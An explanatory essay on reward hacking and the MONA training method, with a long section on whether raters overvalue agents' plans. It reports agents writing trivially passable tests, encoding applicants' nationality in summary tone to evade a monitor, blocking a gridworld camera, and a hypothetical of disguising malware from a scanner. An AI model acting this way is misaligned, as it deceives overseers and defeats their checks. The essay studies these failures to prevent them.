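Developers can also use forecasts to train AI agents, systems that carry out a task over a series of steps. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and may receive a number called a reward. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to a high total reward. In chess, the reward can depend on who won. Most work has no such clear result, so an agent can earn a high reward by doing something its designers would not want, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a chatbot that gets better ratings when it agrees with people may learn to flatter them.

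In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed preventing one kind of reward hacking with forecasts from an overseer, the person (or system standing in for one) whose evaluations train the agent. They called the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), where "myopic" means short-sighted. The agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes the overseer's approval, which depends on where the overseer thinks the step will lead.

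MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward only through several steps taken together. These hacks are often harder to detect than one-step hacks, because the early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that people don't understand. Flattery needs only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it.

### What the agent maximises

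In one of the experiments, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. A second language model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The first model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

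reward for this step + expected sum of all later rewards.

Later rewards sometimes count for less than immediate ones. MONA leaves them out and maximises

immediate reward for this step + approval reward for this step.

The immediate reward is for what the step itself achieves, which is often nothing until the task is finished. The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the chances of later success.

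Suppose a set of varied tests scores 0.9, and the agent's program then passes 60 per cent of them. Suppose also that a set of ten copies of one easy test scores 0.8, and the program passes all ten.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total that ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy copies | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

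Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to a higher reward at the next step. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect which tests the agent learns to write, so the agent learns to write the varied ones. For this to work, the overseer only has to find the varied tests slightly more useful, and doesn't have to recognise the easy ones as part of a hack.

If the overseer gave both sets of tests the same score, MONA would not favour either. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that the scoring model probably scored more comprehensive tests somewhat higher, although its instructions were to check correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA-trained agent did not write trivial tests. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

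Since MONA excludes later rewards, training can encourage long-range planning only through the overseer's approval. For example, an agent will learn to spend its first hour gathering data only if the overseer expects the data to be useful. The approval has to be a forecast, because if it depended on what happened after the step, later rewards could influence the agent again.

### Two ways to forecast a step's value

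Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to form the approval, and two of them rely directly on the overseer's forecast. In the first, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves a step if it would help. In the second, the overseer forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The overseer is in the position of an actor in the first case and an observer in the second.

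The two methods can give different results. Suppose an agent starts building a website with software that the overseer doesn't know how to use. The overseer would see little value in this step if they imagined finishing the site themselves, but might approve it if they expected the agent to use the software well. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first method among the safest but probably too restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out.

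Even the first method would allow an agent to outperform its overseer. If the overseer's forecasts are accurate, the agent learns to choose the step that would be best if the overseer did the rest of the job. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward, on average, as the overseer would. They also prove that if the forecasts accurately predict the results of the best possible continuation, the agent earns as much as any agent could. Neither proof covers inaccurate forecasts.

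The overseer could also ask a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But that forecaster may correctly predict that a step will earn a high reward without revealing that the reward will come from a hack. The overseer could instead base approval on simulated or real outcomes, but this weakens the protection against hacking.

### Tests and loans

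The agents in the test-writing experiment behaved much as in the invented example. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same easy test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less of the reward the researchers measured, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

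In a second experiment, a language model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

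With ordinary training, the agent exceeded that limit without setting off the monitor, because it hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher with "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect it.

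The loan experiment is weak evidence about how good an overseer's judgement has to be. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, but the agent with ordinary training still hid the nationality. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

Both experiments used scoring models instead of human raters. Farquhar and colleagues classify the approval in both as a forecast of a step's value, but the models' instructions were narrower. One model checked whether tests were valid and correct, and the other looked for references to nationality.

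### Adding noise to the forecast

The third experiment varied the quality of the forecast. An agent moved around a four-by-four grid that contained two boxes and had a hole in one corner. It was supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

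To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the best policy for doing the task as intended, with only one box. They then calculated how much future reward an agent following this policy could expect from each position, and used these values as the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA on this approval pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

The researchers then made the approval less accurate by adding random noise with an average of zero. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. MONA's horizon is one step, while ordinary training counts rewards over the whole episode, which could last 50 steps here.

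The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was noisier. The step penalty partly explains this. Under the intended policy, being one step closer to the goal is worth only 0.01, so a step towards it is worth about 0.02 more than a step away. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the step towards the goal will get the higher approval about 92 per cent of the time. This falls to about 56 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and to about 51 per cent with 0.9, one of the levels the researchers used.

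A longer horizon helps because the agent can also learn from the reward of 1 for a box, which has no noise and is much larger than the step penalty. But if the horizon is long enough, training also favours blocking the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without hacking, because they knew what the hack was. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take has to guess a safe horizon.

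The agent avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval, though without approval it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

The noise increased the forecasts' absolute error but left their average signed error at about zero, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an overseer were consistently too optimistic about certain steps.

### Learning the approval from examples

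In practice, nobody can calculate the true value of every step, so developers may have to train a model to estimate it. Heath tried this in the same gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Two simple models learned from examples to predict whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour or to a hack. The approval was the probability of intended behaviour minus the probability of a hack.

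| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval (original results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the DeepMind team had released, so they confirm its calculations but are not a new experiment. In Heath's own run, the agent never hacked, but it also rarely did the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

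The runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did most of them only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or started to hack. Heath's code includes a deliberately misspecified approval, which may resemble a biased overseer more closely than random noise does, but the runs were too short to show how much such an error matters.

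### The limits of short-sighted training

An agent trained with MONA can still hack its reward within a single step. In the test-writing task, it could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. The agent also has an incentive to make its current step look more useful than it is, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward.

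Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They acknowledge that an agent could still arrive at a multi-step hack by accident, if it takes the first step because that step looks good in its own right and the second step is then rewarded too. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

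MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that top players at first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low approval reward, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and should improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. For example, an agent trained to make money might learn to send people malicious software. If developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds the software, ordinary training may teach it to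 compress the files so that the scanner misses them. MONA gives it no reason to learn this, because compressing the files doesn't look useful to the overseer.

### Ngo's objections

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, partly because it makes the overseer's job much harder. If an agent sends an email, the overseer may not know whether it was good until the reply arrives. With ordinary training, the overseer can wait and reward the agent for a good reply, and training will pass some of the credit back to the email, but with myopic training someone has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo thought that training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades, because people would have had to understand the merits of each move.

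This objection is strongest when results arrive quickly and are easy to judge, as in Go. Ngo accepted that training an agent to make decades-long plans would involve forecasts anyway, because nobody can wait that long to give a reward.

He also argued that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. If the overseer rewards steps that seem likely to pay off in ten years, an agent that can plan ten years ahead will earn more. For any approval function, he showed, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

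ordinary reward = approval for this step − γ × best approval available at the next step

Here γ is the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. Ngo concluded that myopic training has no inherent safety advantage. But the equivalence holds only when the reward is built from the approval in this way, and developers may write a different one. In the test-writing and loan experiments, both kinds of training used the same scores for each step, but only ordinary training led to multi-step hacking.

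Ngo's remaining objection is that making the forecast could itself sway the overseer. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If they imagine the propaganda in enough detail, it may persuade them to give that paragraph a higher reward. In Filan's words to Lindner, we can "be reward hacked in our heads". Ngo thought that a forecast too vague to include the propaganda would usually also be too vague to train a capable agent.

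The experiments don't test this objection, because no overseer in them had to imagine what the agent would write next. The objection is a serious problem for an overseer who bases approval on a forecast of what the agent will do. It is less of one for an overseer who imagines writing the rest of the novel personally, because the imagined book would not include the agent's propaganda.

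## Would human raters overvalue an agent's intermediate steps?

If raters are as optimistic about an agent's work as people are about their own, they may overrate the first step of an ambitious plan, and training will teach the agent to take such steps. Under MONA, later rewards would not correct the mistake. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested this whole argument, but researchers have measured several parts of it.

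### When an error changes the agent's choice

A rater's optimism affects what the agent learns only if it changes which step gets the most approval. If two steps are really worth 40 and 35, a rater who adds 10 to both will still prefer the better one.

Optimism about each stage of a plan works differently. Suppose that step A opens a two-stage plan worth 50 and step B opens a ten-stage plan worth 100. A plan is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds, and each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

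value of A = 0.9² × 50 = 40.5

value of B = 0.9¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 34.9

A is the better step, but a rater who thinks each stage succeeds 97 per cent of the time will value A at 47.0 and B at 73.7, and choose B. The rater makes the same small mistake about every stage, and these mistakes compound, inflating the value of A by 16 per cent and more than doubling the value of B.

| Assumed success rate per stage | Value of A | Value of B, if worth 100 | Value of B, if worth 150 |
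|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.0 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| 90% (true rate) | 40.5 | 34.9 | 52.3 |
| 97% | 47.0 | 73.7 | 110.6 |

If B's plan is worth 150 instead, B is the better step, with a true value of 52.3. The optimistic rater now correctly chooses B, while a pessimistic rater who assumes 80 per cent values B at only 16.1 and wrongly rejects it. The pessimist's mistake loses 11.8 points, more than the 5.6 the optimist lost by choosing B when its plan was worth 100.

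When two steps are close in value, a small error in the estimated success rate can lead a rater to choose the worse one. With B worth 100, a rater will prefer it if they put the success rate above 91.7 per cent, less than two points over the true rate. That mistake loses little value because the steps are so close. A rater who assumes 97 per cent can lose much more, because they would still choose B if it were worth only 64. Its true value would then be about 22, little more than half that of A.

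### Actor or observer?

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways for an overseer to forecast a step's value, and the planning fallacy may affect them differently. An overseer who imagines finishing the task personally is likely to take the inside view. But they won't do the work, so the fallacy should be weaker than when people forecast their own work if wishes and excuses cause much of it, and just as strong if people overlook obstacles.

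An overseer who forecasts what the agent will do next is an observer. Observers were cautious about other students' tutorials, perhaps because students know that other students put things off. But in METR's trial of AI coding tools, the outside experts were even more optimistic than the developers. A rater may know much less about how an agent fails than students know about each other. Or they may know only how an older agent failed, which would make them too pessimistic about a better one.

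Even a cautious rater may be swayed by an agent's confidence in its own plan. In the tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues, observers' forecasts correlated with the students' own forecasts at between 0.57 and 0.65. If raters treat an agent's forecasts the same way, an agent could gain approval by sounding more optimistic, even from a rater who discounts all its claims.

People may also be too optimistic about what an agent will do next. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some people supervising agents through tasks with many steps missed the point where the agent went wrong, because it kept working and they expected it to correct itself later.

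That expectation can be reasonable. Suppose the agent in the two-plan example could retry each failed stage once, with the same chance of success. Each stage would then succeed 99 per cent of the time. A would be worth 49.0 and B, at its original value of 100, would be worth 90.4, so the rater who chose B would be right. People who expect an agent to recover are too optimistic only if it recovers less often than they think.

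### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three had faults. In a currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions.

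Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. In one group of 63, they could change neither the plan nor its execution, so they were purely forecasting what the assistant would do. The published scores imply these results for that group:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | flawed | 89% | 0% |
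| Credit card payment | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted the plans 87 per cent of the time on average, while the assistant got the right result 54 per cent of the time. This gap suggests optimism but doesn't prove it, because participants could only answer yes or no. Someone who gave every plan a 54 per cent chance of success would have been right on average, yet could have answered yes every time.

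The results show more clearly that people could hardly tell which plans would work. Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent while the success rate ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. Across all 248 participants, the correlation between trust and plan quality was only 0.056. He and colleagues suggest the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for.

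Reading the plan carefully would not have been enough, because good plans also failed. About a third of the attempts that followed a top-quality plan ended in a wrong result, usually because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

The currency plan failed every time in this group, yet 52 per cent still trusted the result after execution. Other groups could edit the plans before execution, but this didn't make their trust any better calibrated. Their edits improved the currency plan on average but made the three correct plans worse.

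GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents would probably avoid most of these faults. Raters may still find these agents hard to judge, because the participants missed faults in short plans for familiar tasks, and a better agent is likely to make subtler mistakes in longer plans.

### Judging the process instead of the result

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. It reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising the agent.

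When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In the second study, people found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of that process. For the third study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display.

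The samples are too small to give reliable figures, but the mistake is relevant to approval rewards. These participants could check a finished answer, while an overseer who approves a step in advance has no answer yet and has to rely even more on whether the process seems reasonable.

People who rate agents all day may also look less closely than people in a study. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents with spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. It cites a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on.

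### Choosing between two plans

For training, raters mainly need to be able to pick the better of two steps. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this ability with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. Each question came with two AI-written plans for answering it. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, and the researchers then gave them one of the two at random.

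Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0 per cent of the maths questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These figures may understate how well people judge plans, because each plan had only about seven attempts on average. With so few, the researchers would sometimes have picked the wrong plan as the more helpful one, which pulls the agreement towards 50 per cent.

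Another comparison avoids this problem. Participants who received the plan they had chosen were generally neither more accurate nor faster than those who received the plan they had rejected. Participants' choices seem to have contained very little information about which plan would help them.

Many of the flaws appeared only when someone tried to follow the plan. For one trivia question, most people preferred a plan with a single search, but when one participant tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer right. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by an AI agent, and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. So a rater who approves each step because it is correct will still overestimate how often the plan works.

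The participants tended to choose the plan with fewer steps, and shorter plans did help more on the trivia questions. This is evidence against the pattern in the two-plan example, where the rater overvalues the longer plan. But the participants expected to follow the plans themselves and may have wanted to avoid the extra work, whereas someone who rates an agent's plan doesn't have to carry it out.

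### Research ideas before and after the research

Experts can overrate one kind of proposal much more than another. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a research idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written the other 24. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards, without knowing whether a human or the AI had written each idea. Among other things, they rated the proposed method's expected or actual effectiveness from 1 to 10.

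| | Effectiveness expected | Effectiveness after the research | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |

The AI ideas scored 1.2 points higher than the human ideas before the research and about 0.7 points lower after it. With so few projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more (p = 0.003).

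This is the closest researchers have come to measuring an error that changes a ranking. The reviewers had no stake in the projects, and Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics, so the fall in scores did not come from picking the highest-rated ideas. But scores for the human ideas were almost exactly right on average, so the reviewers were not optimistic in general, and something about the AI ideas made them look better than they were. The system that wrote the AI ideas used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer models' ideas may hold up better.

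The study also doesn't cover time or cost, and it measures success by another reviewer's opinion. But it shows that experts can be wrong about how a proposal will turn out, and that the error can depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### AI systems as raters

Developers often use an AI model in place of a human rater, and these models have biases of their own. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs, which fits the idea that people are more cautious when they examine a plan for faults.

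More recent results are mixed. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast their results. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The study also compared each agent's forecasts with those of an outside reader, which was the same model shown only the original paper and the registered designs. The agents were not measurably more accurate than the reader, so designing an experiment did not seem to help a model predict its result.

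Agents can also make the opposite error to the planning fallacy. In *AgentTime* (2026), three agents forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks and overestimated by factors of 1.3 to 3. The error was roughly proportional to task length, so it would rarely change which of two tasks an agent expected to be quicker.

Balepur and colleagues found an error that is more worrying for training when they tested six reward models, which are AI models trained to score answers, usually on people's preferences. A GPT-4o agent followed the same plans that the human participants had used. The reward models gave the higher score to the plan that worked better for the agent only 35 to 43 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question, whereas choosing at random would be right about half the time.

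On the trivia questions, the AI raters, including GPT-4o and the reward models, tended to prefer plans with more steps, but plans with fewer steps worked better for the agent. This is the most direct evidence that a rater can overvalue longer plans, although it comes from older AI models, not people. It also covers only plans for answering questions, a much shorter task than many that agents now do.

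### Training finds the steps that raters overvalue

Even raters who are nearly unbiased on average can train an agent to take overrated steps. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 kinds of step, all with a true value of 40. A rater values 90 of them correctly but rates the other ten at 60, perhaps because they come with impressive explanations. The rater's average error across all 100 is only 2. But the agent will learn to take the ten overrated steps, so the average error on the steps it takes will be 20.

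This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the errors are not due to chance. An agent in training receives many ratings, so random errors tend to cancel out, but an error that raters make every time remains, and a new rater may well share it. Researchers who tested raters only on a random sample of steps could therefore find little bias and miss the problem.

If confident explanations tend to earn more approval, training will make them more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an agent to explain its step before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. Without the explanation, though, the overseer may fail to see the point of a good step.

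Training also removes steps that raters undervalue, and this mistake is harder to notice because the agent no longer takes those steps. In one of Balepur and colleagues' maths questions, most people preferred a plan that used the familiar method of adding up a basketball player's points over all her games and then dividing. Only 30 per cent of those who followed it got the right answer at the first attempt, while everyone who followed the other plan, which worked out the points for a single game, got it right. An agent trained on people's preferences would have learned the worse method, and its developers might never have seen the better one.

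### Late, expensive or harmful?

Most of the evidence for the planning fallacy is about time and cost, which affect a step's value only in some circumstances. Suppose an agent has 20 hours for a job, and a rater expects a quick method to take 8 hours and a thorough one to take 16. Both would actually take 50 per cent longer, so the quick method would succeed in 12 hours, but the thorough one would take 24 and miss the deadline. If the rater prefers the thorough method, their optimism makes the job fail. Without a deadline, the job would only take some extra hours.

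Evidence that people overestimate benefits is less consistent. Planners have overestimated them for railways but not for roads, and the expert reviewers overestimated them for the AI system's research ideas but not for the human ones.

A rater can also predict correctly what will happen and still misjudge whether it is good. Suppose an agent proposes to email all of a company's former customers. The rater correctly expects this to increase sales but doesn't consider the people who asked the company not to contact them. Correcting the rater's optimism about time, cost or success would not prevent this mistake.

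### What researchers have measured

Some parts of the argument have much more evidence than others. The main measurements are below, each with the assumptions needed to apply it to people who rate an agent's steps.

| Part of the argument | Measured | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are too optimistic | Students' finishing dates, budgets for large projects | Raters are too optimistic about an agent's steps |
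| People can't tell which plans will work | Everyday tasks with a GPT-3.5 assistant, maths and trivia questions | Trained raters have the same difficulty with current agents |
| The error is larger for some options | Expert reviews of research ideas, AI raters' preference for longer trivia plans | Human raters overvalue long plans more than short ones |
| The rater's position matters | Students' tutorials, with conflicting results elsewhere | Imagining one's own work leads to more optimism than forecasting the agent's |
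| Training makes the error worse | No measurement with human forecasts | An agent learns to take the steps that raters overvalue most |

The evidence that people struggle to judge plans is stronger than the evidence that they overvalue them. Raters who judged plans poorly but without a consistent bias would still make the agent less capable, but they would not systematically push it towards long, ambitious plans. Lowering the rating of every long plan by a set percentage would not help these raters tell good plans from bad ones.

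### An experiment that would test the argument

Researchers could test the argument with tasks that an agent can repeat many times, such as fixing software that has reliable tests. They would stop the agent at a point where it could choose between several next steps, some of which begin short plans and others long ones. They would then run the agent 100 times after each step and record how often it succeeded. This would estimate each step's success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

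Raters would then estimate each step's chance of success as a percentage, which would show bias in a way that a yes-or-no answer can't. The researchers would pay them for accuracy and randomly assign them either to imagine finishing the task themselves or to forecast how the agent would do. Some of those who imagined finishing the task should then actually finish it, to show whether they had misjudged themselves or just differed from the agent.

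Within each group, some raters would see only the proposed step, and others would also see the agent's plan and its reasons. Some of the plans should contain deliberate faults, as in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which added errors that an AI system might plausibly make, such as unnecessary or misordered steps, to a plan and showed every participant the same version.

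The most important result would be how the signed error changes with plan length. If raters overestimate ten-stage plans by much more than two-stage plans, the argument is right about which error matters. If they overestimate both by the same amount, their optimism may have little effect on what the agent learns. If they underestimate long plans, the agent will learn to choose them too rarely.

If raters' average errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study would need about 140 raters in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between the groups. The researchers should also calculate how much value is lost when raters choose the wrong step, because frequent mistakes between nearly equal steps would do little harm.

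Finally, the researchers would train separate agents on each group's approvals and collect forecasts for the steps those agents take. New raters should make some of these forecasts, to show whether they share the original raters' errors. If the forecasts are more inflated than they were for the steps available before training, the agents have learned to take steps that people overrate. The researchers could then check whether this happens more often when raters see the agent's reasons.

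## Can past outcomes correct raters without becoming the reward?

Raters who are too optimistic about an agent's plans could take the outside view by looking up how similar plans turned out. But MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking only if approval doesn't depend on what happens after the agent's step. If developers try to correct raters' optimism by showing them what happened after that step, the agent may learn to manipulate those results.

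MONA still allows some information about outcomes, because the overseer can look at everything that happened before the step being rated. In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader worried that agents would learn to impress their judges without getting anything done. Someone replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, where an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" but would then see the menu and approve going back. They also recommended showing the overseer the page that a click leads to before the overseer rates the click. This would catch simple mistakes, but the overseer would still learn little about whether a ten-stage plan will work.

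### When a frozen model finishes the task

An overseer could learn more by having a model carry out the rest of the plan and using the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with their loan task. The agent summarised each application as before, but a model that training did not change used the summary to make the loan decision. The reward for that decision was then used as the approval for the agent's summary.

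Reward hacking returned, even though training still counted only the reward for the current step. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, which swayed the frozen model's decision. Freezing the second model stops the agent from developing a private code with its later self, but a gloomy summary can still influence a reader who doesn't know any code.

A separate test suggests that this kind of influence is easy to learn. The researchers gave a frozen model the summaries written by an agent with ordinary training, then compared the two models' loan decisions. Early in training, the frozen model earned almost as much from the summaries as the agent did. By the end it earned about half as much, which suggests that the agent had developed signals that it could use better than other models could.

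The overseer could also finish the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to prevent hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but the agent could still nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator instead, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary training.

### Showing raters the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for the opposite approach, because an AI system can influence a rater's forecast. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that one has it. If the shopper rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, the lie earns a high rating. The researchers therefore simulate what happens next and show it to the rater first. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are:

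immediate rating = expected benefit, given what the rater believes after the conversation

hindsight rating = expected benefit, given the simulated consequences

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by misleading the rater, but this won't raise the hindsight rating if the simulation of the product doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training ratings. The researchers scored each outcome by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. A product with that feature scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the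 cheapest product that had it.

Under one training method, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with an average true value of −0.71, although its satisfaction ratings were close to the maximum. Hindsight training raised the true value to 0.18, and still raised it to 0.12 when the researchers simulated the consequences with the chatbot's own, weaker model. The simulation didn't need to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot could not gain by distorting it.

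The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after (1–5) | True value | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

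People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first. After seeing the result, those who used the one trained on immediate ratings lowered their rating by about 1.1 points, while the other group's average hardly changed. This is some evidence that training on unaided judgments produces work that people overrate. However, the judgments used for training came from a language model, not people.

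The method is harder to apply to long projects. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the rater sees further ahead. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a rater who sees ten steps beyond the present one could still miss up to 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent, of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. The researchers also say a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

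### Which result applies to agents?

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues address flattery, a one-step hack, and that hindsight can encourage multi-step hacks. They cite their frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems that surpass people, they consider it safer to keep using forecasts and handle one-step hacks in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for evaluating the systems' work.

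The loan experiment tests a slightly different method from the shopping study. It automatically used the reward for the loan decision as the approval, whereas a rater in the shopping study saw the consequences and then judged the conversation. But a rater who saw only whether a loan decision was correct would probably have approved the same summaries, because the hidden nationality made the decisions more accurate.

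The more important difference is what counted as success. The shopping simulation showed whether the product had the feature the customer needed, so a better result meant the customer was better off. In the loan data, decisions based on nationality scored better, which the researchers did not want. Seeing the outcome can correct a mistaken forecast, but it doesn't help if the measure of success is wrong.

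Hindsight therefore seems well suited to short tasks whose results people can check. It is riskier for long tasks, where the agent has more chances to influence the result and people find it harder to tell whether a success is real. Raters also need the most help with forecasting on long tasks.

### Success rates for classes of plans

One compromise would be to give raters the success rates of broad classes of past plans, fixed before training begins. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this, so the case for it rests on analysis rather than evidence. The closest work is Heath's gridworld code, which can vary how the approval is produced, how well calibrated it is and how many examples it is learned from. But that approval comes from models trained on examples, not from raters who are given past success rates.

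In the earlier two-plan example, a rater who was too optimistic about each stage wrongly preferred step B, which starts a ten-stage plan worth 100, to step A, which starts a two-stage plan worth 50. If two-stage plans have succeeded 81 per cent of the time and ten-stage plans 35 per cent, a rater who uses those rates will value A at about 40.5 and B at about 35, and choose A.

The rater would have to rely heavily on the record. If they combine it with their own forecasts using the formula from reference-class forecasting, they will still choose B unless they give their own forecasts a weight below about 0.17. Such a low weight may be justified because people judge plans poorly. Developers could also measure the raters' average optimism and subtract it from their forecasts before combining them with the record.

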